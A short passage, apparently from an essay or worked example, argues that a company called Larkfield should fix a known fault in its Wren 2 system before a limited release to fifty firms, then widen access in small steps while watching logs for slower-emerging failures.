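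By these criteria, the manager is right to fix Wren 2's known fault before the first stage. The fifty firms would gain nothing by rediscovering it, and Larkfield can test the fix on practice systems. The two weeks with the firms are useful for finding failures that nobody thought to test for, provided that Larkfield then widens access in small steps and keeps searching its logs for failures that take longer to appear.
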